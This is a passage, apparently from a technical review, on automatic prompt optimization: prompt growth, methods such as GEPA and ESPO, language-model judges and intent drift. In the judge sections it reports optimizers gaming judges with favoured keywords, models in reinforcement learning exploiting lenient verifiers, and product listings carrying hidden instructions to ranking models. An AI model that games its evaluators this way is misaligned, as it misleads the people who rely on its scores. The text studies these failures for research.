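The safeguard that takes the fewest calls is a small held-out set. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 held-out examples took a tenth as many calls as the search. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a small gain takes more examples. If the new prompt changes a quarter of the results, a five-point gain is twice its standard error only with about 400 examples. A shop with 60 spare messages could confirm a gain of about 13 points, but not one of five.

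## Length growth and rules copied from single examples

When a program keeps a rewrite because of a lucky score, it also keeps whatever text the rewrite added, and every later rewrite starts from that text. Over many rounds the prompt gets longer, and some of the added sentences apply to only one training example.

### A one-line prompt that became a page

GEPA's prompt for the second search step of a question-answering system shows both effects. The system searches with the user's question, summarizes the results, and then writes a second search query. The seed prompt for that query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The version GEPA evolved for GPT-4.1 mini fills most of a page, even in the abridged form Agrawal and colleagues print.

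Most of that page elaborates one sound idea, that the second search should look for whatever the first one missed. The idea appears at least six times, under headings about purpose, lessons, query-building and strategy. The page also gives narrower advice, such as the rule mentioned earlier about searching for the wider region when the first document covers only one parish. The sample query for that rule is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

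The prompt therefore mixes three kinds of text, which could just as easily turn up in the shop's sorting prompt:

| Kind of text | GEPA's search prompt | The shop's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | Look for what the first search missed | Choose the topic the customer wants put right |
| Rule for one kind of case | If the summary covers a parish and the question a region, search for the region | File a double charge under billing even if the message mentions a parcel |
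| Trace of one example | "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" | "charged twice for the blue kettle" |

The Madeira query almost certainly comes from a single training question. It may still help, because an example makes the parish rule easier to follow, and it adds only a few words. But it is useless as a query for questions about anywhere else, and a weak target model might copy it. Agrawal and colleagues report no test of the prompt without it. Counting the training examples a sentence applies to is a rough way to tell a rule from a trace of a single example. The parish rule may cover several of the 150 training questions, and the Madeira query probably covers one.

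### Too few errors at a time

GEPA's optimizer model reads three examples per round, so it may meet a kind of error only once, or not at all. *ESPO*, whose method reads every training error at once, estimates how long a model that reads three at a time would need to see every kind. Suppose the current prompt produces $n$ errors of $K$ types, and the rarest type has $n_{\min}$ errors. If the optimizer model reads $m$ random errors per round for $T$ rounds, the chance that it never sees the rarest type is

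$$\left(1-\frac{n_{\min}}{n}\right)^{mT} \le e^{-mT\,n_{\min}/n}$$

No other type is more likely to escape notice, so the chance of missing at least one type is at most $K$ times this. Setting that product equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{n \ln (K/\delta)}{m\, n_{\min}}$$

With 20 errors of five types, two errors in the rarest type, three errors per round and a 5% risk, $T$ is $20 \times 4.61 / 6$, or about 15 rounds.

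Fifteen rounds are enough, but if the other four types have 4, 4, 5 and 5 errors, ten rounds already bring the risk below 5%. However, the estimate is too low for GEPA, which draws three examples at random, many of which the target model got right. If the 20 errors are spread over 70 training examples, the number used in *ESPO*, the optimizer model needs about 35 rounds. The calculation also treats the errors as fixed, although each successful rewrite removes some of them and makes the rest easier to find.

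Prompts grow longer when the optimizer model sees only a few errors at a time, because it writes a rule for each handful without knowing which errors have a common cause. In one run on classifying tweets, ESPO's reflecting model sorted 16 errors into five patterns. Four of the errors were factual sports reports that the target model had called positive because they contained words like "wins" and "legend". A model that read only one of these tweets might add a rule about the word "legend", while a model that read all four could cover them with a one-line rule that reports of results are neutral.

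### Reasons to add and none to delete

Meta-prompts often encourage growth directly, as GEPA's request for niche facts does. In *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), the model that writes new prompts has instructions to keep all existing rules from the parent prompt and, two lines later, to avoid bloat. These conflict when an existing rule turns out to be useless.

The estimate $\hat{S}(p)$ that the program maximizes depends only on the target model's answers, so a sentence that has no effect on them doesn't lower the score. Such a sentence can spread because it was added in the same rewrite as a useful rule. In principle, deletions of useless sentences could spread just as easily. But the optimizer model is mostly shown failures, and a useless sentence seldom causes a failure that can be traced to it. Each round therefore gives the optimizer model a reason to add text and hardly ever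 a reason to remove it. On this account, the growth starts with the optimizer model's habits, and the scoring doesn't check it.

Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutation and crossover, has had the same problem for decades. Programs keep growing after their scores have stopped improving, which researchers call "bloat". Much of the extra code does nothing, such as a branch that never runs. One proposed explanation is that idle code protects the working parts, because a random cut is more likely to hit something harmless. This hardly applies to prompts, since a language model doesn't cut sentences at random. Another explanation is that, for any given score, there are far more long programs than short ones, so a search that drifts among equally good programs tends to reach longer ones. This could apply to prompts too.

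The target model processes every sentence of its prompt, whereas idle code in a program never runs. The trivia about honey in GEPA's deliberately harmful prompt had nothing to do with the task, yet accuracy collapsed. A useless sentence can therefore do harm later, for instance when someone moves the prompt to another model.

### What the 2026 studies measured

*ESPO*'s comparison with GEPA on seven benchmarks used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both target and optimizer. Each search had 70 training and 30 validation examples, and each test had 500. ESPO's reflecting model sorts all the training errors into three to seven patterns. It then writes candidates in four ways: it revises the prompt to address the patterns, merges rules without adding length, softens or removes rules that cause errors, and adds facts taken from the examples. Two further rounds combine and refine the best candidates, and the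 program chooses the winner by a resampling procedure. The weak seeds averaged 214 characters. The study also added parts of the method to GEPA one at a time:

| Method | Average test accuracy (%) | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA | 70.91 | 1,878 |
| GEPA with a length cap | 71.00 | 1,171 |
| GEPA with the four ways of rewriting | 72.39 | 1,924 |
| GEPA with resampled selection | 72.50 | 1,816 |
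| GEPA reading all errors | 73.24 | 1,843 |
| ESPO | 74.67 | 1,004 |

ESPO's prompts were 47% shorter and 3.76 points more accurate than GEPA's on average. On tweets, GEPA's prompt consisted of separate warnings about negation, emoji, rhetorical questions and ambiguous cases, and scored 68.60%. ESPO's covered sarcasm and rhetorical questions in a single sentence and scored 74.78%. The two methods tied on school mathematics, and their differences on HotpotQA and PUPA were within the variation between runs.

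The table fits poorly with the paper's explanation that prompts grew because the optimizer model saw too few errors. If that were the main cause, showing the model every error should have shortened the prompts considerably. Doing so raised accuracy by 2.33 points but shortened the average prompt by only 35 characters. Only the full combination produced short prompts.

Some of the length figures also look doubtful. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt has exactly 2,845 characters on four of the five target models, although the paper describes a separate search for each model. Either the searches shared prompts or the length column contains mistakes. The accuracy comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more reliable, because repeating it with three more random seeds gave nearly the same gap.

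Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, give stronger evidence that growth has causes other than a narrow view of the errors. Their optimizer model receives a report on the whole training set, between 123 and 500 examples, with the failures grouped by type. It also receives instructions to prefer merging and deleting instructions over adding broad new ones. The prompts still grew on all three tasks. On HotpotQA, most of the improvement came early, and the development score then stayed about level while the prompt kept growing. A set of financial formulas showed a similar pattern. On mathematics, the score improved overall but fluctuated, and some later, longer prompts did worse than earlier, shorter ones.

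Their records suggest that the prompts kept growing because some kinds of error, such as arithmetic slips and misused definitions in the mathematics problems, persisted for many rounds. The optimizer model can respond to each report of these errors only by writing instructions. If no instruction can fix them, the prompt will probably keep growing until the run ends.

To avoid such traces, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also instructed the model that diagnosed HotpotQA failures to leave names, dates and other details of the example out of its labels. The winning HotpotQA prompt contains nothing like the Madeira query, but it grew from three lines of general advice to ten dense bullet points, and test accuracy rose from 55.5% to 68.4%. Many of the new rules fit the benchmark's answer key. One is to drop "approximately" from a number, and another covers when to keep "County of" in a place name.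 These rules apply to many HotpotQA questions, so they aren't copied from single examples, but a reader who wanted the facts might prefer to know that a figure was approximate.

Zhu and colleagues found that prompts grew longer on one task and shorter on another. They compared three ways of writing candidate prompts. Each ran for ten rounds of three candidates, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the target and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the optimizer. In the first, the optimizer receives a summary of errors and writes improved versions at a high sampling temperature. The second uses mutation and crossover. The third, SAGE, uses a team of agents that write and run code to analyse the errors, check several hypotheses about their causes, and then revise the prompt.

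On FiNER, a task of sorting items in financial texts into fine categories, SAGE's prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as it gained rules for telling similar categories apart. The simpler methods levelled off at about 3,000. SAGE had the highest accuracy on the training examples, but on the test it scored 76.5%, compared with 77.5% for the error summaries and 76.2% for mutation and crossover. Zhu and colleagues call this overfitting. The test set has only 441 examples, so a one-point difference is four or five examples. It is safer to say that the 9,000 extra tokens improved the training score without measurably improving accuracy on new examples.

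On AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated everyday apps, SAGE's prompts were the shortest, at about 1,500 tokens compared with 3,000 for mutation and crossover. SAGE scored 79.2% and mutation and crossover scored 79.8%, a difference of one task in 168. The instruction to keep every old rule applied on both AppWorld and FiNER, so it can't alone explain the difference in prompt length between them. Zhu and colleagues think that SAGE's analysis found a specific fix on AppWorld. FiNER has many similar categories, so there is a new pair to distinguish in almost every round.

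### When the added text is worth having

A long prompt can hold knowledge that the target model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write programs for a specialized AMD chip, and measured how much of the chip's parallel arithmetic capacity the programs used. When the compiler reported an error, the feedback function looked up relevant passages in the technical manuals, and the optimizer model could add that information to the prompt. With up to ten attempts per program, GPT-4o averaged 4.25% on its own and 16.33% when it could look up the manuals. A single prompt written by GEPA raised the average to 26.85% without access to the manuals. The researchers deliberately optimized the prompt on the same tasks they measured, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on other programs.

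Financial formulas are another case. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced ACE, which collects task-specific lessons in a playbook instead of compressing them into a short instruction. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran it on their formula task with four optimizer models, it scored between 83.0% and 85.5%, while GEPA scored between 74.0% and 78.5%. The task depends on accounting conventions, which are hard to summarize. In ESPO's first round, adding facts from the examples was also the best of the four ways of rewriting on HoVer and PUPA.

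*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) argues, as a general point, for judging a prompt by the useful information it contains. Its weakest set of instructions for an agent was also the shortest, at 392 tokens, compared with 732 for a structured version and 1,010 for one with added safeguards. The weakest version was short because it left out things like guidance on tools and safety limits. But the researchers designed the three versions to differ in quality, so the comparison can't separate the effects of length and content. They also note that the longest version may make the agent more cautious about acting.

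Neither longer nor shorter prompts are reliably better. *Textual User Taste* (2026) compares seven hand-written prompts for writing customer profiles in a recommender system. The longest scored best on factual accuracy and coherence, and a shorter one scored best on specificity. Automatic optimization then produced a competitive prompt of about 2,000 tokens, a third of the length of the best hand-written one. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, which consist mostly of worked examples.

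### When a rewrite throws the details away

If a model rewrites a long text from scratch, the text may suddenly shrink. *Agentic Context Engineering* calls this context collapse and reports a case from AppWorld, in which a language model rewrote an agent's accumulated notes in full at every step. At step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no notes.

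This happened once, in one run, but it shows that one rewrite can destroy what many earlier steps collected. The notes hadn't been very efficient, since 18,282 tokens had raised accuracy by three points. A program that tests each rewrite against its parent, as GEPA does, would probably have rejected the 122-token version. The danger is greatest when the program adopts every rewrite automatically.

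The same paper describes a slower version of the problem, brevity bias, in which optimization drifts towards short, generic prompts. To counter this, ACE makes small edits to the playbook and leaves the rest unchanged. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in a question-answering system of five components that pass text to one another. When each component added to the text it received instead of rewriting it, the score on HotpotQA rose from 24.86 to 32.15. Summarizing the written criticism used to improve the system's prompts lowered the score slightly on all four of the paper's benchmarks, though by less than the variation between runs.

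### Keeping prompts short

The simplest remedy is to limit or penalize length. *ESPO*'s length cap cut GEPA's prompts by 38% and left average accuracy unchanged, which suggests that over a third of the text had no net benefit. But accuracy rose 2.4 points on tweets and fell 4.2 on HotpotQA, where the prompt shrank from 2,845 characters to 751. The cap can't have worked exactly as described, because it was supposed to hold prompts to 1.2 times the length of the seed, but the PUPA seed has 67 characters and the capped prompt has 1,904.

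A charge is more flexible than a cap, because a long rule can stay if it raises the score enough. The program would maximize

$$\hat{S}(p) - \lambda L(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the prompt's length and $\lambda$ the price per character. On HotpotQA, the capped prompt would beat the longer one only if a thousand characters cost at least two points of accuracy. The right price depends on what the owner pays for text. At $3 per million input tokens, the price that *ESPO* gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 12,000-token prompt costs the shop $3,600 for every 100,000 customer messages, before any discount for repeated text. A prompt of a thousand characters, or about 250 tokens, costs about $75.

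In consolidation, the optimizer model is told to merge overlapping rules without making the prompt longer. This suits text like GEPA's search prompt, where one idea appears six times. In ESPO's first round, consolidation beat the other ways of rewriting only on HotpotQA, by one validation question out of 30. It also risks a mild form of context collapse, since the model decides which details to drop.

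A padded prompt can win selection by luck, and ESPO addresses this by resampling. It draws 30 examples at random from its 30 validation examples, with repeats allowed, and notes which candidate scores best on them. It does this 20 times and returns the candidate with the most wins, choosing the shorter one in a tie. On the tweets, a single draw led to a prompt of 1,214 characters that scored 73.8%, and 20 draws led to one of 774 characters that scored 74.8%, a difference of five tweets out of 500.

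Resampling can't supply information that the 30 examples don't contain. The bound in *ESPO* wrongly implies that it can, because its selection error shrinks towards zero as the number of resamples grows, even if the validation set stays the same size. A candidate that scored well by luck on those 30 examples will usually score well on most resamples of them too. The preference for shorter prompts may matter more than resampling, because scores on 30 right-or-wrong examples come in steps of 3.3 points, which makes ties common. On one benchmark, all four ways of rewriting produced a validation score of exactly 80%.

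Ablation means removing a rule and checking whether anything gets worse. ESPO does this loosely, by asking a model which rules seem to apply too often. Melcer and colleagues used a more reliable method on their logic-puzzle prompt, removing sections one at a time and scoring each result. The same procedure would show whether the Madeira query in GEPA's search prompt helps.

Each removal needs its own scoring run, and small validation sets can make useful rules look unnecessary. If a rule matters for one customer message in 50, a set of 30 messages contains no such message about 55% of the time ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$), and deleting the rule then appears harmless. Anyone pruning the shop's prompt therefore needs test messages for each rule they might delete, including the rules for rare complaints.

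## Prompts scored by language-model judges

Suppose the shop also wants a model to write replies to its customers. Staff can label a message "billing", but a complaint about a late parcel has too many good replies for an answer key to list. People could rate the replies, but an optimization run may produce thousands. Researchers and companies therefore often let a language-model judge score the answers, one at a time or in pairs. Companies also want a decent prompt before staff have labelled anything, a need that *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes for text classification in industry.

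### A loop without an answer key

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, describe a loop that uses no correct answers at all. For the shop's replies, it would run as follows:

1. The program picks three customer messages, and the target model answers them under the seed prompt.
2. The optimizer model receives the best prompt so far, its answers and a short statement of what the shop wants. It lists weaknesses in the answers and writes a new prompt.
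3. The target model answers the three messages again under the new prompt.
4. The judge reads the shop's requirements and both sets of answers, and picks the better set. It does this four times in random order, because judges can favour an answer for its position.
5. If the new answers win, the new prompt replaces the old one. The loop runs ten times.

Each round takes eight model calls: one to write the prompt, three to answer the messages and four to judge. A run cost about $0.15 per dataset, compared with $2.71 to $13.14 for five methods that use correct answers. Xiang and colleagues tested the prompts on five benchmarks with answer keys, using GPT-4o mini as the target model. Their method averaged 66.9 without seeing any correct answers, compared with 66.6 for OPRO, which uses them, and 63.8 for a plain "think step by step" prompt. The difference from OPRO is too small to matter.

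The evidence is weaker for tasks such as creative writing and role play, where GPT-4o compared the optimized answers with unoptimized ones and may share the biases of the judge that guided the optimization. Xiang and colleagues admit that they can't remove judge bias entirely, but argue that it doesn't affect the overall trend because the judge's verdict is only a reference for the next round. In their algorithm, however, the verdict alone determines which prompt survives, and every later prompt descends from the survivor. Random ordering cancels a bias toward whichever answer comes first, but not a bias toward longer answers, which would favour the same prompt in all four comparisons.

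Wu and colleagues measured how often a judge picks the right answer. Their program keeps a pool of prompts, has the judge compare the answers they produce in pairs, and spends most of its comparisons on pairs whose order is still uncertain. When two prompts led to different answers on a multiple-choice question, Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct one 89% of the time on puzzles about tracking objects, but only 59% on questions about geometric shapes, where guessing would give 50%. On the shapes questions, the search kept settling on a prompt that ranked about sixth to eighth out of 20. With a perfect judge, it found the best prompt by the fourth round. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised accuracy on the shapes questions from 59% to 87%.

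Wu and colleagues also checked whether their prompts looked good only to the judge that had selected them. Four other models rescored a sample of the answers on a five-point scale, and all four scored these answers higher than those from Xiang and colleagues' method, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. However, a judge had selected both sets of prompts, so the comparison can't show whether both had drifted towards what judges like. Ten volunteers also compared 20 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge 87% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues still warn that their method may favour styles the judge prefers.

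### Errors that point the same way

Some judge errors are random, and others consistently favour the same kind of answer. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) lists three well-documented preferences: answers in a certain position, long or fluent answers, and answers from the judge's own model family. *Context Over Content* (2026) adds that style can mislead even models that check answers for safety. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) suggests that authoritative-sounding references may have the same effect.

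*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives examples from several months of prompt optimization at a company, on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. The judges of code overrated programs that looked tidy. One program had a memory leak that would eventually crash it under load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program had production passwords written into the code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the discarding of errors as defensive error handling.

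The judges of contract work made different mistakes. One clause contained a stray semicolon and an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal. The agent under test reported the illegal term, but the judge failed the agent for not mentioning the semicolon. In another case, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a clause was invalid but explained it differently. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

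Such steady errors matter more to an optimizer than random ones. Write $q(p)$ for the true quality of the answers under prompt $p$, $b(p)$ for any undeserved bonus the judge gives them, and $\varepsilon_n(p)$ for luck on $n$ examples. The judge's average score is then

$$J(p) = q(p) + b(p) + \varepsilon_n(p)$$

More examples shrink the luck but leave the bonus as it was. Suppose the three terms vary independently across candidate prompts, with standard deviations $s$, $t$ and $e$. The genuine part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is then, on average,

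$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + t^2 + e^2}$$

This is the earlier formula for the winner's lead with one added term. In the earlier example, true quality varies by 4 points and luck by 8.4 points with 30 messages. If the judge's bonus also varies by 4 points, about 16% of the winner's lead is genuine. With 300 messages the share rises to 41%, but it can't exceed 50% however many messages there are.

A judge's consistent errors also add up over successive rounds, because each round starts from the previous winner. Random errors may favour a prompt for long replies in one round and a prompt for short replies in the next, but a judge biased toward long replies favours them every time. Held-out examples don't reveal the problem if the same judge scores them, as with the prompts that APE selected for declining to answer.

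### The judge's favoured vocabulary

Wahi reports a case in which an optimizer exploited such an error. The agent had to decide whether each contract clause broke company policy, quote the passage at fault and explain the problem. Human reviewers had done all three for the test cases. The program scored the decision and the quotation mechanically, and a judge decided whether the agent's explanation meant the same as the reviewer's.

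The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimizer model rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

The new prompt broke no rule, and its score made it look like a real improvement. Wahi writes that nothing in the history of edits would have led the optimizer model to the judge's sensitivity to keywords. But the optimizer may have learned of it another way. In Wahi's main system, a separate model reads the failed cases and their verdicts before each rewrite and passes on a diagnosis. Verdicts that faulted explanations for a missing phrase, like the one on the invalid clause, would have been enough to reveal the sensitivity.

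The evidence for this case is thin. It comes from one author's account of internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. All the models were from one family, and each figure comes from a single run. The compliance test suites had at most 19 cases each, and Wahi doesn't say which suite produced these figures. Getting both 23.1% and 80.0% from the same number of cases would take at least 65 cases, so either the figures pool several suites or the number of explanations scored changed between the two measurements. A rise of 57 points is still very unlikely to be luck, even with 15 cases. The claim that precision stayed the same is harder to assess, because Wahi gives no figure for it and so few cases would reveal only a large change.

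Similar behaviour was already known from shorter loops. Wahi cites two 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues on reward hacking that happens without retraining, as a model builds on the earlier outputs and feedback in its context. One found that such feedback loops can lead a model to pursue the measure at the expense of the goal. The other found that a model repeatedly revising its own work can start to exploit its evaluator without being prompted to. In prompt optimization, the exploit outlasts the conversation because the program saves it in a prompt that people reuse.

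### Fifteen product prompts that converged

Shopping assistants built on language models often show customers a ranked list of products, so sellers have a reason to write descriptions that the model will rank highly. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) optimized prompts for rewriting product listings to rank higher. They collected 13,746 shopping requests from Reddit, edited them to sound like requests to a shopping assistant, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. GPT-4.1 used the prompt to rewrite one listing without seeing the request. A ranking model then ordered all ten, and the prompt's score was the average number of places the rewritten listing moved up.

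The researchers began with fifteen very different prompts, including one that asked for a confident tone, one for foreign expressions and one for a creative short story. In each round, GPT-4.1 also acted as the optimizer model, reading the results from four ranking models and revising the prompt. The fifteen optimized prompts were much alike. Most asked for text that matches likely searches, with keywords and synonyms, headings, short bullet points and no invented facts. The researchers scored ten such features by hand. They also compared the prompts' embeddings and found that most of the convergence had happened by the fourth round.

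This convergence doesn't prove that ranking models reward the shared style. All fifteen runs used the same optimizer model, meta-prompt and four rankers, and the optimizer, GPT-4.1, might add headings and bullet points whatever the scores are. In a separate test, Bagga and colleagues found that longer descriptions did no better and that bullet points explained little of the gain in rank. At least some of the layout probably came from the optimizer's default style. Repeating the runs with a different optimizer model would help separate the two causes.

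Most of the gains came from repairing bad starting prompts. With GPT-5 as the ranker, the short-story prompt moved products down 4.38 places before optimization and 0.50 after. GPT-5 was not used in the optimization, and 11 of the 15 optimized prompts left products slightly lower in its rankings than their original descriptions did. With Llama 4 Maverick, one of the four rankers used in the optimization, 14 of the 15 moved products up, by at most 0.67 places.

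Bagga and colleagues also tested whether dishonest descriptions would do better. They had told the rankers to demote misleading descriptions and flag them as questionable. All five rankers flagged every description produced with a prompt for extreme superlatives and guarantees, and GPT-5 moved those products down 4.14 places. The researchers then had the optimizer model revise this prompt to gain rank without being flagged. The final version was a prompt for careful, factual writing. Rankers flagged fewer than 8% of the resulting descriptions, and GPT-5 moved the products up 0.52 places. Three volunteers separately rated 100 rewrites from one of the fifteen optimized prompts at 91 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listing. They deducted points mostly for ordinary marketing claims, such as calling a pair of flip-flops stylish.

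These results suggest that an optimizer can drift towards honesty if the judge penalizes dishonesty effectively, but not all the rankers did. Descriptions with hidden instructions to the ranker moved products down 3.75 places with GPT-5 and up 3.40 places with Llama 4 Maverick, so a seller who optimized against Llama alone would have had a strong incentive to include them. The study also didn't measure whether customers ended up with better products, so it doesn't show that higher-ranked descriptions are better for buyers.

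### Which errors get exploited

Every judge has faults, but an optimizer can exploit only those it comes across. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with reinforcement learning instead of prompt optimization. A small model solved mathematics problems, and its only reward was a judge's verdict. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each worthless answer, the researchers calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

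$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step, here 256. The propensity $\hat{p}$ is how often the model gives the worthless answer at the start of training, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. A worthless answer that the model gives 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. One that the model gives only 0.3% of the time but the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step.

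The model began to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first worthless answer it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but that answer was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The setting was artificial because the model hardly ever gave these answers by itself, so the researchers first trained it to give them sometimes. If the same holds for prompts, the most worrying judge errors are those that reward what optimizer models write anyway, such as headings, confident wording and technical terms.

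Better judges may be harder to exploit. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning with a judge's verdict as the reward. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged its own solutions to puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. With three of four judging prompts, it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The fourth prompt spelled out the checks more explicitly, and training with it worked as well as training with a program that checked the arithmetic.

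When GPT-4o judged another small model's solutions to difficult integrals, the small model's score rose from 50% to 67%, even though GPT-4o itself scored only 42% on the same test. Simonds and colleagues confirmed the gain by checking the final answers by hand. They report that GPT-4o resisted exploitation better than the small judge and depended less on the wording of its instructions, but they give no measurements of this resistance. Checking an integral is also much easier than finding one, but some tasks, such as writing customer replies, give a judge no comparable check.

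More capable judges aren't necessarily harder to exploit either. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the largest judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 2026, accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer to 85% of the problems. One of the smaller judges, xVerify, with only half a billion weights, accepted each worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems. Of two closely related judges, the one that graded ordinary answers more accurately was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one.

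### Tuning the judge

The obvious way to fix a judge's known faults is to rewrite its instructions. Wahi tried this for six rounds with the code-quality judge, which rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its rating exactly matched the reference rating, and its average error in points.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact match (%) | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
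| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score cap for memory leaks in server code | 46.3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score cap for a similar leak in interface code | 42.6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewording the rubric didn't help. The last round kept the same rubric and reversed the order of the judge's output. A judge that gives its score first can only justify it afterwards. Similarly, GEPA's seed prompt for GSM8K made the target model answer before reasoning. Wahi argues that a judge can ignore a rubric's advice but has to follow the output order. In the production system, Wahi also let mechanical checks overrule a model's approval of a new prompt.

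The improvement in round 6 is smaller than it looks. Each directory counts for 1.85 percentage points, so the judge matched the reference on 28 directories instead of 23, and only three more than in round 1. Even if the reordering corrected five ratings and made no others wrong, chance would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. The lower average error makes a real improvement more likely. But human experts had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on their ratings rated the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement with another model.

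A judge prompt, like any other prompt, can overfit the set used to tune it. Wahi's judge prompt matched the reference on 80% of its small tuning set and on 51.9% of all 54 directories. The paper gives the size of the tuning set as ten cases in one place and 15 in another. If the set was the 15 directories with human ratings, the judge matched the reference on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The ratings for those 39 came from a different source, which may explain part of the drop.

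Other studies have had more success with rewording. *HPSS* (2025) searched automatically for better judge prompts and raised a Qwen model's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from 72.5% to 80.5%. Kleinkop and colleagues had a judge rate chatbot conversations from an online shop and compared its ratings with human ratings. In one of their methods, a stronger model reads recent human ratings and writes twelve new rubrics, and the program keeps the best rubric among these and the current one. With GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, a mid-sized version of this method had 58% less error than a fixed prompt in one set of runs. Their loop tested more alternatives per round than Wahi's and probably started from a weaker prompt, which could explain its greater success.

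The gain depended on conditions staying the same. Partway through these runs, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations, and the rewritten rubric then made 12% more error than the fixed prompt. After further rewriting on new human ratings, it was ahead again, by 25%. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubric had specialized in the earlier mix, though they didn't test this explanation. Their judge also received a human rating after every conversation. A shop that uses a judge because people can't rate everything would have far fewer ratings for detecting such a change.

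## Whether rewritten prompts keep to the original task

The shop's optimizer model could drop the instruction to answer "unclear" while tidying up the prompt, as in the earlier example. Scoring could also lead to its removal. If staff had labelled vague messages "billing" to clear a backlog, every "unclear" answer would count as an error, and a prompt without the instruction would score higher. Both are cases of intent drift, in which a rewritten prompt moves away from what its author asked for. Correcting the labels would address the scoring problem, but preventing accidental deletions would still require more careful rewriting.

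### Rewriting without a score

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) measured how texts change when a model rewrites them repeatedly with no score to guide it. A model rewrote a text, another copy of the model rewrote the result, and so on for 50 steps. Each copy saw only the latest version and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers used six models and 20 starting texts, ran every combination five times, and tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

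They wanted to know whether texts that started out different ended up alike. For each property, they fitted a straight line

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

where $x_0$ is the property's value in the starting text and $x_{50}$ its value after 50 rewrites. If $s$ lies between 0 and 1, applying the line again and again leads to the value $I/(1-s)$, which they call an attractor, with a strength of $1-s$. Suppose $I$ is 300 characters and $s$ is 0.4. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 580 after two, while a text of 200 characters grows to 380 and then 452. Both are heading for 500. The idea comes from research on human culture that builds on Sperber's work, and his redrawn star is an example.

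Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense, but any slope below one counts, so the pull can be very weak. The pull was weakest when the instruction was to rephrase and strongest when it was to continue the text, which suggests that a meta-prompt asking for the same meaning helps somewhat. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral. The change after one rewrite was a poor predictor of the change after fifty.

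None of the four properties captures meaning, so a chain could keep a text's length and tone but drop one of its exceptions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) comes closer to measuring meaning, because it tracked how information changed as texts passed through chains of translations. The information became more distorted along the chain. Making the sampling less random and the instructions tighter reduced the distortion but didn't prevent it.

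Optimizer models are usually asked to improve a text, which leaves more room for change than asking them to rephrase it. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave four models 50 problems each in scientific ideas, programming and mathematics. After the first answer, they deliberately withheld the original problem and showed each model only its own previous answer and a short request, for eleven more turns. Some requests were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal, such as faster code or more detail.

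Programs deteriorated the most. Claude Sonnet 4's first answers passed the tests on up to 90% of the problems, but pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. When the requests were vague, its code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The tests probably expected code that fitted a particular context, which the model could no longer see. Requests with a goal moved the answers towards that goal, but asking for speed made Claude's code less readable and much more complicated than the problem required.

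In mathematics, the answers seemed to improve. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to elaborate on each step, its measured accuracy rose from about 7% to 82%. That would be a remarkable gain for a small model working on very hard problems it is no longer shown. Another model graded the solutions against the answer key, and it may have accepted long, detailed solutions too readily.

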